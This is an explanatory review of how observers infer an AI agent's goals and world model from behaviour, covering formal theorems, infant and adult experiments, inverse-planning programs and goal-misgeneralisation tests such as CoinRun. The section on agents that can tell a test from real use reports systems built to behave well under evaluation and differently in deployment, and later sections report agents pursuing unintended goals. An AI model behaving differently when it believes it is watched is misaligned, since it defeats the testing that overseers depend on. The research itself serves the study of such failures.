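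| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcome, treatment 0 | Usual outcome, treatment 1 | Model 1 with drug, treatment 0 | Model 1 with drug, treatment 1 | Model 2 with drug, treatment 0 | Model 2 with drug, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
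| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Good outcomes | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Without the second drug, the two models make the same predictions, so no amount of training data could distinguish them. With the drug, a system with model 1 will prescribe treatment 1 and a system with model 2 will prescribe treatment 0. The models' predictions are still the same for patients of types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was at level 1 even without the drug. Their predictions differ for the other three types because the training data contain no examples of how those patients respond at level 1.

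An observer who knew exactly how the drug works would have the same difficulty. Suppose model 1 is correct but the system believes model 2. It will prescribe the worse treatment while trying to achieve the outcome its designers wanted. Anyone who assumed that the system understood the drug would conclude that it had some other goal.

### When an observer can rule out an action

The training data limit what the system can believe about the drug. Patients already at level 1 make up 40% of the total, and treatment 1 works for all of them. If it fails for everyone else, its success rate with the drug is 40%, which is its worst case. Treatment 0 works for half of the patients at level 1, or 20% of the total, so its best case is 20% + 60% = 80%. The system could therefore believe that the advantage of treatment 1 is as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 or, by the same reasoning, as high as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

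Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out an action exactly when its best case is worse than another action's worst case. If no action meets this condition, there are always two world models that fit the data but disagree about which action is better. (When the agent sees information about each case before deciding, the formula also accounts for uncertainty about how many of the remaining cases would show the same information.) An agent is therefore more predictable if the training environment often produced the new conditions by itself. With the same success rates at level 1, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of the training patients were at that level.

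Data from more environments tighten the bounds, provided that the agent is grounded in those environments too. Suppose the second drug fixes both blood pressure and heart rate, and only 30% of ordinary patients have both at the new levels. If treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half, treatment 1's success rate is at least 30% and treatment 0's is at most 15% + 70% = 85%. Now suppose the system has also worked in a trial that fixed heart rate alone. In that trial, 70% of patients had blood pressure at the new level, and among them treatment 1 again worked for all and treatment 0 for half. Treatment 1's worst case rises to 70% and treatment 0's best case falls to 35% + 30% = 65%, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. In general, the observer compares one action's highest worst case across the environments with the other action's lowest best case.

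All this requires the system to know how its environment has changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that blood pressure now works differently, and not how, the observer can't rule out any action, whatever the training data were. For example, the system might believe that every patient's level has switched, and the data contain nothing about that. Partial information helps a little. In one case, the system moves to a hospital with older patients and knows that 90% of them are at level 1. For patients at that level, the advantage it sees in treatment 1 is then at least −0.55, whereas without the figure it could be −1. The observer still can't rule out either treatment.

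The bounds also widen if the system's beliefs about the training environment are slightly wrong. When Bellot and colleagues allowed an error of up to 0.1 in its probabilities, the range for the advantage of treatment 1 grew from [−0.4, 0.8] to [−0.55, 0.88].

So far the observer has known the goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system with its own idea of health, which only roughly matches the outcome that doctors measure. Suppose the system's criterion indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where the doctors' measurement does. The advantage of treatment 1 by the system's criterion then lies between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer can't assume any relation between the two criteria, the advantage can be anything from −1 to 1. Uncertainty about the goal adds to the uncertainty about beliefs, even in the environment where the system's predictions are known to be right.

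These worst-case ranges give an improbable world model as much weight as a plausible one. In model 2, treatment 1 fails for every patient whose blood pressure the drug changes, and a doctor may have good reason to doubt that any well-trained system would believe this. With a prior over world models, an observer could assign a probability to each prescription. Knowledge of causal structure would also help. If the observer knew that the system believed the two groups of patients differed in no relevant way except blood pressure, then the system should expect everyone on the drug to respond like the patients already at level 1. The system would then prescribe treatment 1, which works for all of those patients.

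### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Other theorems show that an agent's behaviour can reveal almost all of its world model if the agent succeeds in a wide enough range of conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that knows how its environment has changed and still makes good decisions. The observer knows the agent's utility function and sees its policy under every change that alters one variable without regard to the others, and under every random mixture of such changes. For almost all environments that meet the paper's conditions, the observer can then reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect the utility. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is optimal, and for small shortfalls from optimality the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The proof covers only tasks where the decision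 doesn't influence the rest of the environment, such as classifying patients by risk.

The proof uses mixtures at which the agent changes its decision, much as the lottery method did for rewards. Suppose the medical AI system has model 2 and can't see blood pressure. It knows what share of its patients take the second drug, but not which ones. Treatment 1 is better by 20 percentage points without the drug and worse by 40 points with it. These effects cancel when one third of the patients take the drug, so the system switches to treatment 0 above that share, whereas with model 1 it would never switch. An observer who knew the 20-point advantage from the training data could calculate the 40-point disadvantage from the switching point.

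This is consistent with the medical example, because Bellot and colleagues' observer has to predict the prescription before seeing the system treat patients on the second drug. Richens and Everitt's observer has already seen the agent's behaviour under that change and all the others. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent copes well with those changes. In their illustration, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. An observer who has watched the doctor only on the old ward doesn't know whether the doctor can make good decisions on the new one without trial and error.

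In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the goals and keep the environment the same. Their agent accepts goals as instructions, including goals with many steps, and the observer can learn the environment's dynamics by giving it either-or goals. Suppose a robot must try a stiff door ten times. It succeeds if it first turns left and the door then opens at most k times, or if it first turns right and the door then opens more than k times. If each try works with probability 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A competent robot therefore turns right when k is 6 and left when k is 7, and the observer can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.7.

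Let P be the true probability, n the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate, so that it achieves each such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then the observer's estimate is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. Longer goals give a better estimate even if the agent often fails. But if an agent is competent only at goals it must reach on its next step, we can infer nothing about these probabilities from its behaviour, even if it is optimal at those goals. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals of every length, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer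 goals.

Later work relaxes the theorem's conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to partially observed environments and to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over the goals. It also explains that hidden states are an obstacle because different hidden mechanisms can give the same observable results on every goal of limited length. An agent's success then shows that it keeps track of the distinctions its goals test, but not necessarily which mechanism is real.

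The results differ mainly in what the observer already knows and how much behaviour they see.

| Result | What the observer assumes | What the observer sees | What the observer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGregor and colleagues | The agent is rational | Its whole policy | Many combinations of belief and goal, some of them absurd |
| Bellot and colleagues | The goal is known and the agent predicts correctly in training | Decisions and results in training | Limits on decisions in a new environment |
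| Richens and Everitt | The goal is known and the agent copes with a large set of changes | Its policy under all those changes | Causal relations among the variables that matter to the goal |
| Richens and colleagues | The agent succeeds at many known goals | Its policy for each goal in one environment | The dynamics of that environment |

Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and IRL derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues derive a world model from a policy and a goal. An observer who knows only the policy lacks both the world model and the goal, but could infer the world model first and then the goal if the agent follows instructions. For example, the observer could tell the delivery robot to find the charger, learn from its route where it believes the charger is, and use that knowledge to interpret its other trips.

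That procedure needs the robot's actual beliefs, which may be false, but the theorem recovers the true dynamics. Richens and colleagues point out that the same proof recovers the agent's own world model if the agent does well according to that model instead of in reality. The observer would still have to assume that the robot has the same beliefs when it acts without instructions.

A model recovered in one environment would not settle the medical case either. As Richens and colleagues note, the environment's dynamics usually don't show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent can therefore achieve every goal in its usual environment without knowing what would happen if someone set one of those variables directly. Nayebi proves that even knowing the effect of every action generally doesn't determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted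 differently, so an observer with this knowledge still can't infer some of the agent's beliefs. Bellot and colleagues find a similar limit for fairness, since a system's behaviour in training can't show whether it believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group.

### Agents that can tell a test from real use

Anyone who tests an AI system has to consider whether it believes it is being tested. The system might always pursue the intended goal, or do so only when it believes it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that test results can't distinguish these possibilities. The argument assumes that testers see a finite set of interactions and that the system may react to cues correlated with testing. It also assumes that two hypotheses about the system predict the same behaviour in every tested interaction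 and different behaviour elsewhere. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the system's actions and the testers' inputs. These are the same under both hypotheses, so the record is equally likely under both and leaves their prior odds unchanged.

This theorem establishes little, because its last assumption nearly states its conclusion. The proof doesn't need the cues, since two goals that agreed on the delivery robot's first trip were indistinguishable for the same reason, although the robot wasn't aware of any test. The result also doesn't show that the worrying hypothesis is probable for any real system, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. The cues do matter for what testers should do next, because running more tests of a kind the system can recognise won't help.

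Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, and another takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. The second agent was programmed to behave this way, so the results illustrate the argument but add no evidence for it. The example also suggests a remedy, since testers would have found the difference by removing some guardrails.

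Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give one label when a notice said it was being evaluated and another when the notice said it was deployed. The model did this perfectly on new prompts but usually failed when the notice was reworded. So people can deliberately produce test-dependent behaviour with ordinary training methods. Finding out whether these methods also produce it by accident takes evidence from real systems.

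A more useful result limits how much an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and deployment. If the two are equally common, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in nats, that the agent's observations give about which one it is in. For example, if the only cue is a yes-or-no sign that is right 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and the limit is 10 percentage points. If the sign is right 75% of the time, the limit is about 51 points.

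Santos-Grueiro concludes that testers need to look inside the system as well as at its behaviour. Judging by the bound, making tests harder to recognise could also help, though this has limits. A difference of one percentage point may be too much if the action is disastrous. The observations in the formula also include everything the agent can see, so a system that would misuse a bank account only if the money were real may learn whether it is real from the first payment.

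## Experiments with people and programs that infer goals

According to the theorems, an observer who assumes nothing about an agent cannot infer its goal. Yet people infer goals from a few seconds of behaviour. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. An onlooker might guess that she has changed her mind about where to go, or that she has just posted a letter and is off to her next errand. Psychologists and computer scientists have used experiments with infants, adults and computer programs to work out some of the assumptions behind such guesses.

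### Detours and obstacles

Infants seem to start assuming in their first year that agents take an efficient route to what they want. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, repeatedly showed infants an animation in which a small circle jumped over a rectangle and touched a large circle. Once the infants were used to this, the researchers showed them two new animations without the rectangle. In one, the small circle made the same jump over empty space. In the other, it went straight to the large circle.

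Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. If they had remembered only the movement, they should have looked longer at the straight approach. Instead they looked longer at the familiar jump, and the straight approach did not revive their interest.

A control group first saw the same jump, but with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. These infants later looked equally long at both new animations. Gergely, in *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, explains that they could not make sense of the jump as a way to reach the large circle, because a shorter path was open, so they had no particular expectation. Only the rectangle's position differed between the two groups, and it determined whether "reach the large circle" was a good explanation of the jump.

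Gergely argues that infants can use the same principle to infer a goal or an obstacle they haven't seen. In another animation, a large ball follows a small one. The small ball slips through a narrow gap, the large ball goes round, and both leave the screen before the infants see how the chase ends. The infants have to infer a goal that would make the detour sensible, such as catching the small ball. In a third kind of animation, they see the action and the goal but have to infer that a hidden obstacle is in the way.

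Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accepted that the infants had attributed a goal to the circle but denied that they had judged it rational. They thought infants simply expect a thing that pursues a target to adjust its movements when the target or a barrier moves. They also objected that if only efficient agents count as having goals, nobody could ever pursue a goal irrationally. An infant would then see no goal in a ball that cleared the barrier with a couple of somersaults. The two accounts differ about what goes on in the infant's mind, but on both, the infant needs to know about the barrier to interpret the jump.

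Infants may also infer an agent's goal without any idea of what it believes. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, report the same looking pattern at nine months and suggest that infants explain an action by its outcome and the actual state of the world. Such explanations fail when someone acts on a false belief or pretends, and Csibra and Gergely propose that children later learn to add beliefs and desires to them. An observer who ignored beliefs would misread the delivery robot with the out-of-date map.

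### A lamp and a blanket

György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király asked in 2002 whether a constraint also changes what infants copy. Infants aged 14 months watched an adult light a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Her hands were free for one group, while for the other she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. When the infants got the lamp a week later, 9 of the 13 who had seen free hands used their heads (69%), compared with 3 of the 14 who had seen occupied hands (21%). All of them used their hands as well.

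The researchers thought the infants had judged whether the odd action was reasonable. Bayes' rule shows why a constraint on the adult should matter to an observer deciding whether her goal is "light the lamp" or "light the lamp with the head". Suppose an adult with free hands would use her head 5% of the time if she only wanted light, and 90% of the time if she wanted to use her head. If the two goals start out equally probable, seeing the head touch raises the probability of the second to 95%. If her hands are occupied, she would use her head 90% of the time under either goal, so the probability stays at 50%.

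It is much less clear whether 14-month-olds reason like this. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) replicated the original result, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. But they suspected that the sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket had distracted the infants. In a new condition, the adult was already wrapped up during a five-minute warm-up and played without using her hands. This gave the infants even more opportunity to notice that her hands were occupied, so on the original explanation few should have copied the head touch, but 11 of 15 did.

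This is strong evidence against the original explanation, but the evidence for distraction is weaker. When Beisert and colleagues placed two red smiley faces on the table beside an adult with free hands, 8 of 15 infants copied the head touch, a rate that did not differ significantly from the rate in either of the original conditions.

Markus Paulus and colleagues propose a rival account, that infants copy movements that match their own. An infant who leans forward to touch a lamp with its head usually rests its hands on the table, as the adult did when her hands were free. Infants also copied her often when she had a ball under each hand. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that other explanations fit those results. The account also has trouble explaining Beisert's warm-up condition, in which infants copied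 an adult whose hands were under a blanket.

Two of the original researchers came to doubt their own explanation. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely point out that no result could have disproved it, because both copying and not copying had counted as signs of rational inference. They now think that infants treat an action as a lesson if the adult makes eye contact and talks to them. When she lights the lamp with her head although her hands are free, the infants conclude that using the head is part of the lesson. In the new experiments, 14-month-olds copied the head touch only when the adult had communicated with them in this way.

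In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) gave no such cues and did not act cold. Between 40% and 50% of the 63 children copied the head touch, with no significant difference between visible and covered hands. One of the two studies had only 10 children in the visible group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Other researchers have tried the test on chimpanzees and dogs. *Popperian Dogs*, a 2026 review, still raises the question of whether dogs are "rational imitators".

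The detour experiment has held up better. Király and colleagues list more than a dozen looking-time and eye-tracking studies that support its conclusion. Looking times depend only on the infant expecting something, whereas copying also depends on what the infant noticed, what it can do and what it thinks the adult wants from it.

### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, turned the principle behind the infant studies into a calculation, and in 2009 they compared it in detail with the judgements of adults. An observer who knows an agent's planner can run it backwards with Bayes' rule, which they call inverse planning. Their agent prefers cheaper ways to its goal but does not always take them:

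P(a | s, g) = exp(−βC(s, a, g)) / (sum of exp(−βC(s, b, g)) over all actions b)

C(s, a, g) is the expected total cost of reaching goal g if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule from the earlier theorems, with cost in place of reward, and a higher β again means fewer mistakes. The likelihood of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

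Suppose an agent comes to a wall with a gap in it. Two goals lie on the far side, A near the top and B near the bottom. The route round the top of the wall is 4 units longer than the route through the gap if the agent is heading for B, and 1 unit shorter if it is heading for A. If we treat this as a single choice and set β to 0.5, the agent goes round with probability 1/(1 + e^2) = 0.12 if it is heading for B and 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.62 if it is heading for A. If A and B start out equally probable, an observer who sees the agent go round should give A a probability of 84%. If the wall has no gap, every agent has to go round, so the probability of A stays at 50%.

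The answer also depends on β. With β at 2 instead of 0.5, the same detour makes A more than 99.9% probable.

Baker and colleagues told 16 adults that they would see aliens moving towards one of three marked places, A, B or C, on a grid of 17 by 9 squares. The aliens could not pass through walls but could use gaps. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers varied the wall, the path and the position of C across 99 animations.

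A gap in the wall changed people's ratings much as it changed the results of the calculation. When an alien went round a wall with a gap, people rated B much less likely than when it took the same path round a solid wall. A few steps later, the alien's latest moves fitted A and B equally well, but people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B because the alien had ignored the gap.

In another experiment, 16 people saw a whole path and then judged which goal the alien had had in mind at an earlier point. In a further one, 23 people watched up to four paths by the same alien and judged which of two new paths it would take from a different starting place. The table shows the correlation between each of four models and people's answers, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

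| Model | Goal during the path | Goal looking back | Next path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal may change along the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One goal, with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the last move pointed at | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the crude rule in the last row did almost as well as the best model, because on most paths an agent's last move points at its goal. The rule's errors came from the cases where the gap provided the evidence.

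The third column shows the drawback of a model that lets goals change. It can explain nearly any path afterwards, but it then predicts further arbitrary changes. People who saw an alien pass through the same out-of-the-way square from several starting points expected it to do so again. Baker and colleagues compare this to a commute home, where one small detour may mean nothing but a detour of several blocks past the same corner every week suggests a stop at a shop. A goal with an extra stop fits the path better but has a lower prior probability, so the observer needs to see a large or repeated detour before accepting it.

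No single model was best in all three tasks. People seem to consider different kinds of goals in different situations, and Baker and colleagues have no rule for predicting which. The high correlations show only that the models agreed with people. The aliens were circles whose paths the researchers had drawn, so nobody could check the ratings against real goals.

### Costs and rewards

In the mazes, an agent's goal was always worth the trip. In 2016, Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues proposed a more general account, the naive utility calculus, in which people assume that an agent chooses the option with the highest utility, its reward minus its cost. Liu (2021) describes cost and reward as separable causes of action, because either can change while the other stays the same.

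Suppose a child can pick up an apple with 1 unit of effort or climb to a shelf for an orange with 4. If the child climbs, the orange must be worth at least 3 units more to them than the apple. If the child takes the apple, the orange is worth at most 3 units more, so the child may still prefer oranges. Effort measures value here much as the lotteries did earlier. But the observer must know how much effort each option takes this particular child, since a child who can't climb will take the apple however much they want the orange.

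Liu and Spelke (2016) note that five-year-olds already interpret actions in this way, but that the origins of the ability were an open question. In 2017 Shari Liu and three colleagues reported an experiment in which ten-month-olds watched a cartoon figure that would clear a higher barrier for one target than for another. When both targets were equally easy to reach, the infants expected the figure to choose the one it had worked harder for.

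### Goals behind failed plans

A noisy agent makes mistakes at random, one step at a time. People often fail differently, by following a plan they haven't thought through. Suppose an agent has one key and faces three locked doors. The first leads to a red gem. The second leads towards a blue gem, but another locked door blocks the way. The third leads to two more keys. The agent can reach the blue gem only by using its key on the third door, but it opens the second and gets stuck.

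An optimal agent would not have opened the second door for either gem. A Boltzmann-rational agent might, but opening it puts both gems out of reach, which is about equally bad for both goals, so the observer learns almost nothing about which gem the agent wants. Most people would conclude that the agent wanted the blue gem and didn't look far enough ahead. If a short-sighted agent opens the second door 30% of the time when it wants the blue gem and 1% of the time when it wants the red one, the probability that it wants the blue gem becomes 97%.

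*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), a program that reasons in this way. SIPS assumes that an agent considers only a limited number of states when it searches for a plan. The agent then carries out a partial plan towards the most promising state it found, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The limit varies at random and is unlikely to be very low or very high.

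SIPS starts with a set of hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. The main tests used ten hypotheses for each goal. When the agent moves, SIPS extends only the plans that have run out and gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the move. It can drop unlikely hypotheses and later bring back a discarded goal that has become more plausible. SIPS saves a great deal of computing because it never has to work out a complete policy for every goal in advance.

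Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first compared SIPS with human observers in mazes with doors, keys and three gems. Eight people watched ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their inferences correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of Bayesian IRL, which assumed Boltzmann noise. In one maze the agent picked up a key, then turned back for a second key that it needed only for the blue gem. People and SIPS then switched to the blue gem as the likely goal, while Bayesian IRL still rated the yellow one more likely, because under random noise an agent is fairly likely to undo its own steps.

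In larger tests the agents were programs, so the true goal was known. The table shows how often each method ranked that goal first after three quarters of the path. The last column is for a version of Bayesian IRL that had access to the paths in advance, which a real-time observer would not have.

| Task | Candidate goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
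| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL scored 33% and 5%, the same as guessing, because it could not finish its calculations in those tasks. Much of the advantage of SIPS was therefore speed. In the gem mazes, SIPS took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 for ordinary Bayesian IRL. It also needed less evidence there, as it was right 74% of the time a quarter of the way along the path, compared with 44% for the version with advance access.

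These tests favoured SIPS in one respect. Some of the paths came from optimal agents, and the rest came from the same model of limited planning that SIPS assumes, with the same settings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tested SIPS on paths by five people. It identified the right goal 79% of the time in the gem mazes and 73% with the blocks, well above chance. But accuracy with the blocks fell to 43% when the agents judged their distance from the goal by a cruder rule than SIPS assumed. SIPS also still relies on the normative assumption that an agent plans sensibly within a limited search.

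### False beliefs about the controls

People also fail because they are wrong about what their actions do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine proposed that an action that looks like a mistake may be nearly optimal under the user's internal dynamics, the rules by which the user believes the environment works.

Suppose someone steers a drone with a button. They believe each press moves it 1 metre, but each press moves it 2. They press three times, then stop. An observer who assumes they understand the button will conclude that they wanted the drone to fly 6 metres, while one who knows what they believe will conclude that they wanted 3.

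We can't tell these possibilities apart from the three presses alone, because someone who wants to fly 6 metres and believes each press moves the drone 2 metres would also press three times, as would someone who wants to fly 3 metres and believes each press moves it 1 metre. Reddy and colleagues resolved this by first watching users on tasks with known goals. If we ask the person to fly 4 metres and they press four times, they evidently believe that each press moves the drone 1 metre. We can then use that belief to infer their goal on tasks where we don't know it.

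A program can also use the inferred belief to help the user. It works out what the user expected each action to do and substitutes an action that has that effect. Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated users and with 12 people who landed a spacecraft in a video game. Allowing for false beliefs helped the researchers infer more accurately what users were trying to do, and the assistance improved the players' landings.

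The method depends on the belief staying the same between the two kinds of task. Someone who practises with the drone will soon notice that it flies too far. An observer who keeps using the old belief will then underestimate how far the person wants it to fly. Learning the delivery robot's beliefs by giving it a known goal, as suggested earlier, has the same weakness.

### What a room shows about its occupants

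Sometimes an observer sees only the results of behaviour. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and four colleagues consider a robot that enters a room where people have been living. Someone has told it to cross the room, and the shortest path leads through a vase. The instruction doesn't mention the vase, but the vase is still standing after people have moved about the room for some time, which suggests that they took care not to break it.

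The likelihood here is the probability that people with a given reward function would have left the room as it is:

P(state | reward) = sum of P(history | reward) over all histories that end in that state

Suppose people who don't care about the vase knock it over on 10% of their trips across the room, and people who do care never knock it over. If nobody cares, the chance that the vase is still standing after 20 trips is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If both hypotheses start at 50%, an intact vase after 20 trips makes it 89% probable that people care. After one trip, the probability would be only 53%. The robot therefore needs to know roughly how long people have been there and how easily vases break. It can't learn anything this way about actions that leave no trace, such as walking across a carpet.

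Shah's group turned this into an algorithm and tested it in small simulated environments designed to illustrate the idea. It inferred some side effects that a robot should avoid and some preferences about how people wanted things arranged. The algorithm was given the correct dynamics and a short list of features that might matter. In a real house, the vase might have survived because it is heavy, or because somebody replaces it whenever it breaks. An investigator could use the same reasoning to learn something about a software agent from the files it left alone, but only if they knew how often an agent indifferent to those files would have changed them.

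### Who supplied the candidate goals

In all these experiments with adults and programs, the researchers had narrowed the problem before the observer saw anything. The people who watched the aliens knew that the aliens were agents and could see the three possible goals as letters on the screen. SIPS chose among 3 to 20 goals, always including the right one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this an important limitation, because people can pursue infinitely many goals, and many of the goals observers see them pursue are only steps towards others.

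People's answers also depend on the candidate goals, much as adding "reach the carpet" changed the probabilities for the delivery robot. In some of Baker's mazes, moving C onto the alien's route made people rate A and B as less likely, although the alien's path had not changed.

Recent work has begun to generate the list of candidate goals automatically instead of by hand. AutoToM (Zhining Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to propose what a person might want or believe, and Bayesian inverse planning to weigh the proposals. If the result is too uncertain, it adds further mental states or considers more of the person's behaviour. It did better than earlier methods on five sets of test questions, mostly about characters in stories and household scenes. But language models learn about goals largely from what people write about people, so they may not propose a goal that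 only an unusual training process would produce.

Observers also assumed that a longer path takes an alien more effort. Baker and colleagues never told participants this, and treated it as an assumption people bring to any such task. It is sensible for people and animals, which get tired, but a software agent may have no reason to save steps unless its training penalised them. For such an agent, going round the wall and going through the gap are equally good ways to reach either goal, so it would take each route half the time. The detour that made A 84% probable would then leave it at 50%.

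An observer could be told the right costs, or learn them by watching the system on tasks with known goals. SIPS did reasonably well with human players although nobody knew exactly how they planned, so a rough model of an agent can be good enough. That result doesn't show how rough the model can be for an AI system. Finding out requires systems whose goals the experimenters can determine independently.

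## Tests of trained agents in changed environments

The people who trained an agent know what they rewarded and in which situations, so they can work out which other goals would have earned the same reward. They can then run a test much like the delivery robot's third trip. They change the environment so that the intended goal and a rival, which required the same actions during training, now require different ones, and see which goal the agent's behaviour fits.

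The agent has to remain competent after the change. If it wanders aimlessly or gets stuck, its behaviour is about equally probable under both goals, so the experimenters learn little about which one it has.

### CoinRun

The best-known test of this kind uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the level, and nothing for anything else. In all of these levels the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent whose goal was to reach the coin would have earned the same reward as one whose goal was to reach the right-hand end.

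The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Other agents they trained from different random starting points did the same.

An agent with no interest in coins will still run into some by accident, so Langosco's group worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. The trained agent touched the coin more often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on its behaviour.

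They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more of them reduced it further. The two goals still earned the same reward in the other 98%, so nearly all the improvement came from the few levels where the coin had moved. An observer who knows that the training levels included a few misplaced coins has good reason to give "get the coin" a much higher prior before seeing the agent play.

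Levels in which the intended goal and its rival call for different behaviour may have no effect if they are too rare in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers the risk greatest when the share of such levels is close to zero in training and close to one in use. If the share in training is one in 10,000, an agent with the rival goal loses almost no reward on average, so ordinary training hardly corrects it. The proposed remedy, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, is to concentrate training on the levels where the agent's score falls furthest below the best possible, so that the rare levels keep recurring.

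The agent's behaviour in the first test fitted several goals. It might have been trying to reach the right-hand end, get to the wall, or just move right. So the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, which fits "move right" and counts against "get to the wall".

They compared this with the critic, a second component of the system that estimates how much reward to expect from each situation and guides the training of the component that chooses the moves. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. When the agent ran through the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have wrongly expected it to stop there.

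Two of the group's other experiments tested which of two possible goals an agent had learned. In one, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went for the gem (89% of 102 cases), so it had learned the colour more than the shape. In the other, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It had learned to treat collecting keys as something like a goal in itself.

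### A guide that goes the wrong way

Langosco's group designed its environments to produce the failure, but Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a case they came across in an agent built for other research. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changes between episodes. It gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training it often had a companion that knew the order, and it learned to follow that companion.

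In the test, the companion visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and was penalised repeatedly, although its observations included the rewards it had just received. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its behaviour fitted the goal "follow the companion", which in training had led to the same places as "visit the spheres in the right order".

For comparison, the researchers turned the agent's view of the world upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a failure of ability, and it does less harm because a stuck agent collects few penalties.

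Shah's group builds the distinction into its definition. A system shows goal misgeneralisation only if it could have pursued the intended goal in the new situation but behaves in a way that fits a different goal instead. Their provisional test of whether it could is whether a little extra training or a better prompt would make the system do the task well. It is not entirely clear that the agent in the spheres example could have pursued the intended goal. It could still find its way around, but working out the order by trial and error takes more ability than that.

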